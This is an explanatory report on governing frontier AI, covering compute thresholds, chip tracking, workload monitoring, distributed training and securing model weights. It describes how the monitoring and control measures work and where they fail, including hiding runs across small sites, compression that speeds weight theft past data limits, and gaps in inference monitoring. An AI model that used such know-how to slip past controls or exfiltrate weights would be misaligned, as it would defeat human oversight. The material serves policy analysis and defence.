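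In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger teacher model. These can be worked answers or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. They are more informative than ordinary text, much of which is repetitive or wrong. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute.

As a rule of thumb, Pistillo and Villalobos assume that distillation reduces the compute needed by up to ten times, but the results they cite vary widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving, while MiniMA's developers reported a 50-fold saving. Related methods can also produce a student that outperforms its teacher. In kickstarting, an agent learns a task with help from trained agents and then continues on its own. One such agent needed only about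 a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and its final score was 42% higher.

A developer can train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student model that falls below. Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. A law could cover every student of a teacher above the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for models that reuse others, to 10^24 FLOP in Europe. To apply the second, regulators would need only the student's training compute and the developer's admission that it had a teacher. The first is more accurate, but regulators would have to know about unreleased models.

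The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data toward a model's training total, but this captures little of the compute that a student model gains from when it is trained on a teacher model's output. If a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B generated 100 billion tokens for a student, generating them would take 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Training the teacher took almost 500 times as much, and none of that counts toward the student's total.

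Distillation requires a teacher model that someone has already built, so it spreads existing abilities more than it creates new ones. A compute threshold can still give regulators warning of a new ability if it covers the first developer to reach it, even if it doesn't cover the copies. How long others take to catch up depends on who can get the teacher's weights or outputs.

### When the best model is not the biggest

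Reinforcement learning also weakens the connection between training compute and ability. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pre-training compute, because scaling laws described pre-training and fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. But they acknowledged that improvements made after pre-training could raise a model's ability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so a small part of the compute could account for a large part of the ability.

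Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so leaving it out of the count would now miss a substantial amount of training. But counting it does not restore the old relationship between compute and ability, because a FLOP of one kind of training may add much more ability than a FLOP of another. When a method is new, the first additions of compute tend to improve the model a lot, and a developer may get a better model by moving compute to that method than by training a larger network. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute.

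OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly, with around a fifth of the training compute by Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI also concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5. A regulator who prioritized the three models by training compute would have scrutinized GPT-5 least.

The decline was probably temporary. If Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP is about right, the leading developers have gone back to much larger training runs. Compute still matters a great deal once everyone has adopted a method. It is least reliable as a guide to capability just after a new method arrives, when regulators also know least about what the new models can do.

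### A filter with gaps

Sara Hooker, who led the research group Cohere For AI, argued that compute thresholds were a poor way to govern AI. Cohere, which develops language models itself, set out her argument in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Better data, fine-tuning and new designs can make a model more capable without much extra compute, and the danger also depends on how people use it. Small models often outperform large ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B. A fixed threshold could therefore burden harmless models, miss dangerous ones and give developers a reason to stay just below it.

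The comparison with Falcon is weaker evidence against using compute than it appears, because it is based on parameters and the laws use compute. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters as the Llama model, but its developer reported training it on 3.5 trillion tokens, against about 15 trillion for Llama, so it used only about five times as much compute. The Llama model was also newer, so the result is what algorithmic progress would predict and does not contradict scaling laws within a generation of models.

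Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk, but they want to use it as a first filter, then use tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. Compute has advantages over any test as a first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training begins and at little expense, and the threshold exempts small developers. A law could also require some precautions at once for models above the threshold, as long as developers could drop them if tests later showed they were unnecessary.

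This answers half of Hooker's criticism. It is acceptable for a filter to catch harmless models, since testing will clear them, but missing a dangerous model is much worse because it might never be tested. Heim and Koessler accept that some models with little compute could be dangerous and expect other regulations to address part of the problem. They also argue that compute is relatively hard to evade because a developer who uses less of it generally gets a weaker model. That is much less certain now that distillation and inference can reduce the training compute a developer needs.

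Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written after Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on regulating AI, that training compute should not be used alone and may work best as an initial filter, if lawmakers use it at all. The problems they listed included the shift toward inference, the difficulty of accounting for distillation, and the large differences in compute between models for text, images and other media. They added that compute doesn't measure how many people use a model.

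More than 60 people and organizations responded to a draft. Those who commented on compute thresholds disagreed about how useful they were, but all acknowledged significant flaws. Bommasani and colleagues also advised against generic measures of company size, such as the revenue test in SB 53, because small firms can build influential models.

The European Commission can designate models below the threshold, and a scientific panel can alert it to risky ones. This only partly makes up for the models the threshold misses, because someone has to notice them first, and the threshold was meant to be the way to identify them.

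### Moving the line

Legislators can keep a threshold fixed, lower it as methods improve, define it by performance, or tie it to the largest current model, and each choice produces different mistakes.

| Type of threshold | Dangerous models it misses | Harmless models it catches | What the regulator needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | More each year, as methods improve | More each year, as large runs become routine | Each model's training compute |
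| Lowered with efficiency | Many, if the line falls too slowly | Many, if it falls too fast | The yearly efficiency gain |
| Matched to a past model's performance | Those whose dangerous abilities the tests do not cover | Those that score well but do little harm | Test results, which arrive after training |
| Relative to the largest model | Older or smaller models that remain dangerous | The largest models, whatever their risk | The leader's training compute |

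A fixed threshold is the easiest to plan for, but somebody has to reconsider it. Heim and Koessler see better methods as a reason to lower it, and evidence that covered models are safe, or that society has learned to cope with them, as a reason to raise it. The Commission can change the European figure without a new act of parliament. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators also be able to replace the measure itself.

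Lowering the threshold automatically would require an estimate of g, and published estimates differ by a factor of 20. Suppose a law set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and divided it by 3 each year, when the true yearly gain was 10-fold. After three years the threshold would be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but 10^23 would be enough to match what 10^26 could achieve at the start, so the threshold would be 37 times too high. The opposite mistake could be worse for developers. If the law divided the threshold by 60 each year and the true gain was 3-fold, the threshold would be 400 times too low after two years. It would then cover hundreds of models, based on Pistillo and Villalobos's count for the end of 2024.

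A draft of California's SB 1047 avoided this problem by referring to performance. It covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to do as well on common tests as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Such a rule doesn't require an estimate of g and would catch many distilled models. But developers cannot be sure how well a model will perform before they train it, and public tests are no longer useful once the best models all score near the maximum. The legislature replaced this wording with fixed amounts of compute and money, and Newsom vetoed the final bill in 2024.

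Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute would keep the number of new models it covers manageable. But the threshold would rise as the largest models grew, even as better methods reduced the compute needed for dangerous abilities that regulators already know about. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. If the largest runs keep growing at that rate and methods improve tenfold each year, the gap between the threshold and the compute needed for a known dangerous ability would widen by a factor of 40 every year.

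A relative threshold makes more sense for dangers nobody has identified yet, since these are most likely to appear first in the most capable models. A known danger needs a threshold that falls over time, or a test of the ability itself. A law could use a relative threshold to decide which new models need the closest study, and a lower one to track abilities already found to be dangerous.

A ban on training above a certain amount of compute would have less room for error than a reporting duty. Barnett gives two conditions for such a ban to work: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and every model that developers can train below the limit must remain safe. As methods improve, governments would have to lower the limit and look for smaller clusters. At a limit of 10^23 FLOP, they would have to find a hundred chips running for a month.

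## Can governments know where AI chips are and what they are computing?

To enforce a limit on compute, a government has to know how many chips exist, where they are and what they are running. Today governments mostly rely on what companies tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, US and UK rules it reviewed came with an independent technical way to check a developer's compute figures. Ansari also rated the maturity of 20 hardware mechanisms that could provide such checks, from those that work now to those that exist only as ideas. The ones an international agreement would need most, such as meters built into chips, were the least mature.

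### Counting the chips

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. Advanced AI chips depend on TSMC for fabrication and for packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. They also need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that inspectors could follow every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a known data center. Because there are so few plants, governments could halt production if tracking failed. A secret factory for frontier chips would currently be too large and complex to build. Seven of the eight proposed international agreements they compared would include a register of chip locations.

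US export licenses show officials who is buying the chips and where they are supposed to go, but not where they go next. Tao Burga, a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress think tank, told AI Frontiers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Smugglers often buy through shell companies in countries that the controls do not cover. A shipment may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and any of them can divert it.

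Researchers can trace most existing chips to an owner, but far fewer to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide:

| What Epoch AI could establish | Chips |
|---|---|
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 million |
| Held by smaller companies and unknown owners | 3.36 million |
| Located in an identified facility | About 3 million, or 15% of the total |

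Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so a government with tax records and intelligence agencies could find more. But hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

Estimates of smuggling are even rougher. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, drew on six news outlets that had together reported tens to hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled in 2024. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Researchers extrapolate such estimates from the ten or so schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, by guessing what share of all smuggling those schemes represent. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is uncovered, but ten times the known amount if only a tenth is.

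NVIDIA calls the problem a drop in the bucket. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware, in *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, that recent court cases showed diversion of less than half of 1%. But court cases include only smugglers who were caught. The estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is about 2% of Epoch AI's worldwide count, but if those chips were all H100s in one cluster, they could perform 10^27 FLOP in about nine weeks at 40% utilization. Smuggled chips are actually scattered among many buyers, which makes them less useful for a single large run.

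Chips are occasionally discovered by accident. The Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of NVIDIA's banned B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, because the servers' monitoring software was visible from outside. Lava could not tell where in the network the servers were.

A finished model can also contain evidence of which chips were used to make it. Before training, a developer fills the model with pseudorandom numbers, whose arrangement depends on the type of chip that generates them. Will Depue found that traces of this pattern can survive training, according to Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*. In one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Depue reproduced 445 rows of the starting weights exactly on a B300, but not on an older H100. Six models from four Chinese companies had traces of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow those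 companies to import. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had already disclosed their hardware.

This works only when a developer publishes the weights, and it identifies the type of chip but not the country where it was used. A Chinese company that rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia would leave the same traces as one that smuggled them into China.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

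Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that a chip is nearby. In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and the time taken:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 1 millisecond can be at most 150 kilometers away. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the maximum distance to about 100 kilometers. The chip is usually closer than that, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

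A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal from a server in Singapore would take about 17 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shenzhen and return, even in a straight line through a vacuum. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, rates signal delay as less precise than GPS but much harder to fake.

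A slow reply could mean that the chip is in China or that the network is congested, so officials would have to treat it as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Location estimates are imprecise even when the network works well. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An error that size is enough to confuse Singapore with the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait.

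The check also verifies only the key's location, and the key might no longer be in the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access could extract it. They propose recognizing each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* compared ping-based checks with GPS, inventory software and inspections in person, by mail and by video. It found that only pings and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. CSET simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions about costs and smuggling, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. It recommends using pings to produce leads and sending inspectors to follow them up. It also warns that the method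 has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

CSET's recommendation suits law enforcement, which aims to catch large smuggling rings and make smuggling more expensive. Enforcing a ban on dangerous training runs would require more, because a chip that never responds might be broken, switched off or running somewhere else.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centers abroad without importing anything, and ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that they get two-fifths of their AI compute this way. All of those chips could pass a location check. In November 2026 a Commerce Department rule capped the compute that Chinese firms can rent and required licenses for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The four Southeast Asian countries had become some of the world's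 largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies.

### The chip bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was close to making some form of chip tracking mandatory. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed had given it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

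| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese firms' remote use of chips overseas |
| Match Act | Push allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and require US permission to service restricted machines already there |

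The Senate had put all three into its version of the defense bill by November, when *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported growing momentum for them. At the time, lawmakers were questioning NVIDIA about its dealings with the Singapore company Megaspeed.

The Chip Security Act might not lead to ping-based checks, because periodic audits at the customer's site would also satisfy it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department a choice of about four kinds of mechanism and a year to require one. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a customer could rearrange its chips before the auditors arrive. That seems right, although the department could require surprise visits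 in its own rules. As worded, the bill applies to chips that a company exports or transfers after the rule begins, so a chip that is already abroad and stays where it is would not need a mechanism.

Industry and lawmakers disagreed publicly about whether tracking was possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill and a former physicist, said NVIDIA representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not confirm this. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* partly supports Foster, listing several checks that governments could have running in about a year.

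NVIDIA then undercut the association's argument. On November 30 it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the US would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on each server sends readings from the chips to NVIDIA. On the two newest generations, cryptographic checks also confirm that the chip is genuine.

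Fleet Intelligence is a working product, but it covers only slightly more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of Epoch AI's worldwide count. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes the new requirement as part of a broader push by NVIDIA to improve its compliance. The company gave no starting date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, no penalties for customers that refuse. It plans to inspect sites in person after delivery, but it would still be checking its own customers. To avoid this conflict of interest, CSET recommends that a certified third party run any ping-based system.

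### Telling training from other work

A cluster training a large model behaves differently from one serving users. During training, thousands of chips work on the same step, exchange results and start the next one together. They draw a lot of power for weeks, and most of their data traffic stays inside the building. Chips that serve users work in smaller groups. Their load rises and falls with the time of day, and questions and answers constantly pass in and out of the building.

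Software can learn to recognize these patterns. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using measurements such as power, network bandwidth and how busy each chip was. That accuracy would still produce many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 large jobs are training runs, and that the classifier is right about 95% of the training runs and 95% of the other jobs. It would find 19 of the 20 runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Inspectors could probably check all 68 flagged jobs. However, nobody has systematically tested how well classifiers work when the operator tries to disguise the job.

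Reinforcement learning also blurs the pattern, because generating attempts at problems is the same work for the chips as answering users' questions.

Most methods of checking what a cluster computes are less developed than methods of locating it:

| Method | What it could show | Stage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Each customer's chip-hours, chip types and network layout | Product | Does not cover companies that own their chips |
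| Power metering | That a large cluster is running | Product, for rough detection | Cannot separate AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like training | Prototype, usable with cooperative providers | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Monitoring devices attached to the hardware | What passes between chips and how much power they use | Proposal | Inspectors must be able to trust the device and its installation |
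| Meters inside the chip | How many operations the chip has performed | Proposal | Existing counters are not tamper-resistant |
| Re-running a sample | Whether a declared training run took place as described | Proposal | Does not find undeclared work |

A meter inside the chip would give regulators the most direct measurement. NVIDIA's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's basic software can access them. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each allowing a set amount of work before it needs a new license. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another proposal would enclose a separate processor with the chip to monitor everything that goes in or out. This design is easier to protect, but the whole system would fail if somebody defeated that processor.

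Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a meter, and that the meter would take another four years to become widespread. On that estimate, the process would take at least five and a half years. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 each year, which is the lowest estimate, the compute needed would fall about 400-fold in that time.

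Re-running a sample would not require new chips. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training and records the data it used between them. An inspector picks a few of these intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next and compares the result. Small rounding differences between runs are normal, so the comparison has to allow for them. The chance of finding a false record depends on how much of the record is false:

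chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Here f is the share of intervals that the developer falsified and n is the number the inspector repeats. If 30% are false, repeating ten gives a 97% chance of finding at least one false interval. If only 1% are false, the chance is about 10%. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting widespread falsification than a small change.

The developer could also declare one training run honestly and carry out another in secret, so the records would have to account for all of every chip's time. A cluster that could perform 10^26 FLOP in six months would need only a tenth of its capacity to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in that time.

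No single method is good enough, so some researchers propose combining them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One consists of security features inside the chip, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers were fully independent, all six together would miss fewer than 2%. But a government determined to cheat would control both the building and the staff, so it could weaken several layers at once. Much of the equipment also has yet to be built or tested against a serious opponent.

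Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about clusters that inspectors know about. If monitoring leaves doubt about what a cluster is doing, inspectors can have it switched off and check that it stays off.

### Monitoring inference

Providers that serve models to users already keep detailed records for billing and detecting abuse. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 are based on technology already in commercial use. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly with five.

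This makes inference look easier to govern than training, but the rating covers only whether the technology exists. The technology works best when an honest provider is monitoring its customers. None of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a government that runs the models itself, and regulators would be relying on a provider's own evidence even if it wanted to hide something from them. Safeguards inside a model are also lost if someone with the weights retrains it. Ansari's ratings apply to large commercial providers, so they do not cover models that people run on their own machines.

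Even identifying customers is harder for inference than for training. A company that rents thousands of chips for three months to train a model is easy to notice and negotiates a contract. Inference involves a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by other programs, and one customer can spread its requests over many accounts.

### Training spread over many sites

Governments can use satellite images to look for large data centers, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this works reliably only above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s. Even a cluster of that size could perform 10^25 FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilization. If a developer could divide a training run among many smaller sites, satellites might miss all of them.

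Slow connections are the main obstacle. The chips in a training run normally combine their updates after every step, and a step may take only seconds. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one set of updates at two bytes per parameter comes to 144 gigabytes. Sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 19 minutes, so the chips would spend almost all their time waiting.

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that lets sites train separately for about 500 steps before combining their results. If a step takes 10 seconds, the sites train for 83 minutes and then exchange data for 19 minutes, which is tolerable. Compressing the updates shortens the exchange. But the sites' versions of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make training less efficient.

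If each site holds a full copy of the model, memory sets the site's minimum size. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights and the figures used to update them. A model with 72 billion parameters needs 1.2 terabytes, or about 15 H100s, and one with a trillion parameters needs 200 H100s. A site with 200 H100s would draw about 200 kilowatts, a fiftieth of the satellite limit, and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Developers can split a single copy of the model across sites, but the sites must then exchange data within every training step, so slow connections become a problem again.

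So far, groups training models over the internet are well behind the frontier. In late 2024, Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. In March 2026, its developers described its training run as the largest of this kind. The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only a twentieth of the European threshold. If the leading models take 10^27 FLOP, as David Sacks says, they use about 2,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did.

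Better methods could make runs of this size more worrying even if they never catch up with the frontier. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, a run the size of Covenant-72B's could match today's frontier in a little over three years. If it falls threefold each year, that would take seven years.

The frontier companies also divide training between sites, but they do it because their runs are so large. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers for this reason. These data centers are easy to find and have fast private links between them. But an inspector at one site would see only part of the run, so regulators would have to add up the compute from all of them. Ansari notes that workload classifiers also become less accurate when a customer spreads training across several providers.

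Splitting up a training run does not reduce the number of chips needed and, with current methods, may increase it. A developer hiding a frontier run would still have to acquire thousands of chips unnoticed. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, governments will still be able to track new chips but will lose the ability to find hidden ones. Chips that left the factory before tracking began would be the hardest to account for.

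### Privacy, trade secrets and sovereignty

Critics of tracking worry that it could become surveillance. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, replies that ping-based checks would reveal only a chip's approximate region, not the model or data on it. Chip operators already record each processor's power use and temperature, which reveal more than a ping would. The group's reply is a good answer for location checks, but it doesn't address methods meant to show what a cluster is computing. When a cluster is running inference, monitoring can reach individual users' questions.

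Trade secrets raise a similar problem. To repeat part of a training run, an inspector needs the developer's data, code and weights, which are what a competitor would most like to steal. Ansari describes a less intrusive proposal, in which cloud companies would count a customer's chip-hours and alert the government when the total nears a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Inspectors could also repeat part of the run on computers that stay inside the developer's building. Cryptographic proofs might eventually confirm a training run without revealing its contents, but they are among the least mature mechanisms in Ansari's survey.

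Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a more basic objection, that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The rental figures support this. But a chip found in China without a license is suspicious in any context, and the bill is meant to find those chips.

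Monitoring software can also create security problems. Lava found the chips at China Telecom through a tool that operators install to monitor their own servers and that does not always require a password. A tracking program on millions of chips would be a much more attractive target for attackers, so its security would matter as much as its accuracy.

Sovereignty is a harder problem, because foreign governments may not want chips in their data centers that report to an American company or agency, however little they report. In the summer of 2025, Beijing summoned NVIDIA over location tracking and other alleged security risks in its H20 chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Two weeks later, SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that American investigators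 were hiding tracking devices in some shipments. CSIS, another Washington think tank, asks in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* whether tracking requirements would preserve global trust in American technology.

CSET's certified third party would not satisfy a government that distrusts the US government, since BIS would do the certifying. Ansari suggests following the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors use seals that show when someone has tampered with equipment. Chips would not have to be impossible to break into, as long as inspectors could later tell that someone had. But inspectors can only check a seal if the host country lets them in. Countries that refuse may also look for other chip suppliers. Ansari warns that the period in which a few companies control production is already ending, and may be over before chips with built-in meters become common.

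## Can a model's weights be kept in known hands?

Inspectors can look for the chips used in a frontier training run, but a finished model is much harder to find. Barnett estimates that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a terabyte of weights, and 16 leave some memory for running the model. A cluster of 16 draws about 16 kilowatts, roughly 1/600 of the 10 megawatts at which satellite searches become reliable. The 3.36 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to smaller companies and unknown owners could form about 200,000 such clusters.

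Control therefore becomes much harder once training ends. A government has to watch large clusters to prevent a training run, but it would also have to watch small ones to contain a model whose weights have escaped. Barnett concludes that it would take far fewer resources to avoid training a catastrophically dangerous model than to contain one afterward.

The number of chips still limits what someone can do with a copy of a model. Sixteen chips can serve only a modest number of users or agents at once, and running a model for much longer on each problem takes more hardware. Barnett accepts that if a model is dangerous only with a lot of inference, the danger may be confined to large clusters that governments already monitor. Having few chips is less of a limit for an attacker who needs only a few successes.

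### Protecting the file from theft

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out the usual way of grading weight security. The report, published by the research organization RAND in 2024, identifies 38 ways to attack the weights and defines five security levels according to which attackers each should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
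| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

The levels are defined by attackers rather than equipment, so a developer that changes nothing can drop a level as attackers improve. Even level 5 doesn't guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first draft of a detailed standard for that level, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" the top agencies' most important operations.

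Outsiders mostly don't know which level a company has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker could give only a personal estimate because the companies had not stated their levels publicly.

Anthropic introduced protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They aim to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's own assessment. They do not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, or governments that can chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, including itself, could currently stop those attackers. ASL-3 is roughly equivalent to RAND's level 3, except that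 it does not cover the more skilled insiders.

Anthropic lists ten controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, only approved programs can run, and staff need physical security keys to log in. The public version of the assessment omits caveats about six of the ten, and readers cannot tell which six.

Anthropic's weight security has had little outside checking. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects part of Anthropic's board, has had the power to request an external review of the company's risk reports. It did not request one for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI use and found several new weaknesses, but did not audit weight security.

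Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards its models need, used to require stronger security as the models became more dangerous. Anthropic changed this when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, explaining that it might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. It cited RAND's view that robust protection against states was "currently not possible" and would require help from national security agencies. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the recommendations refer to RAND's security level 4.

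*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, objects that if the recommendations describe what it takes to keep everyone safe, a developer that does less is not doing enough. The revised policy also weakened the consequence of missing the security standard. A developer without the required security was previously supposed to hold back, but it can now publish its shortcomings and continue.

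Anthropic plans to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, according to its published roadmap. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main systems under much stricter security, and it planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. But it thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. The models most worth stealing could therefore exist before the improvements are finished.

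Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, partly to improve protection against theft, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Dario Amodei called the delay a precaution, not a response to an incident, and said he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was moving more than 100 additional employees into safety and security work, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic has therefore made weight security a condition of this training run, but it alone decides whether it has met that condition.

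Protecting the weights would still leave the methods used to produce them exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation. Unlike someone who steals the weights, a thief who learns a better training method still needs the chips to train a model, so limits on compute continue to matter.

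### Slowing the file down

One of Anthropic's ten controls limits how much data can leave its systems. Such a limit uses the size of the weights against a thief, who has to send the whole file out over a network:

days to leave = size of the weights / (compression factor × daily limit)

If a developer limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to copy out a terabyte of weights. Compressing the file tenfold first cuts that to 10 days, and the developer would have to lower the limit to 1 gigabyte a day to bring it back to 100. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression could shorten such a theft from months to days.

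A data limit only delays theft, so its value depends on how quickly the developer detects intruders. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at its data-labeling vendors had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use. The key had given access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for roughly two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could use the model but had no access to its weights. Still, an intruder who went unnoticed for two weeks would have had time to complete the 10-day theft in the example.

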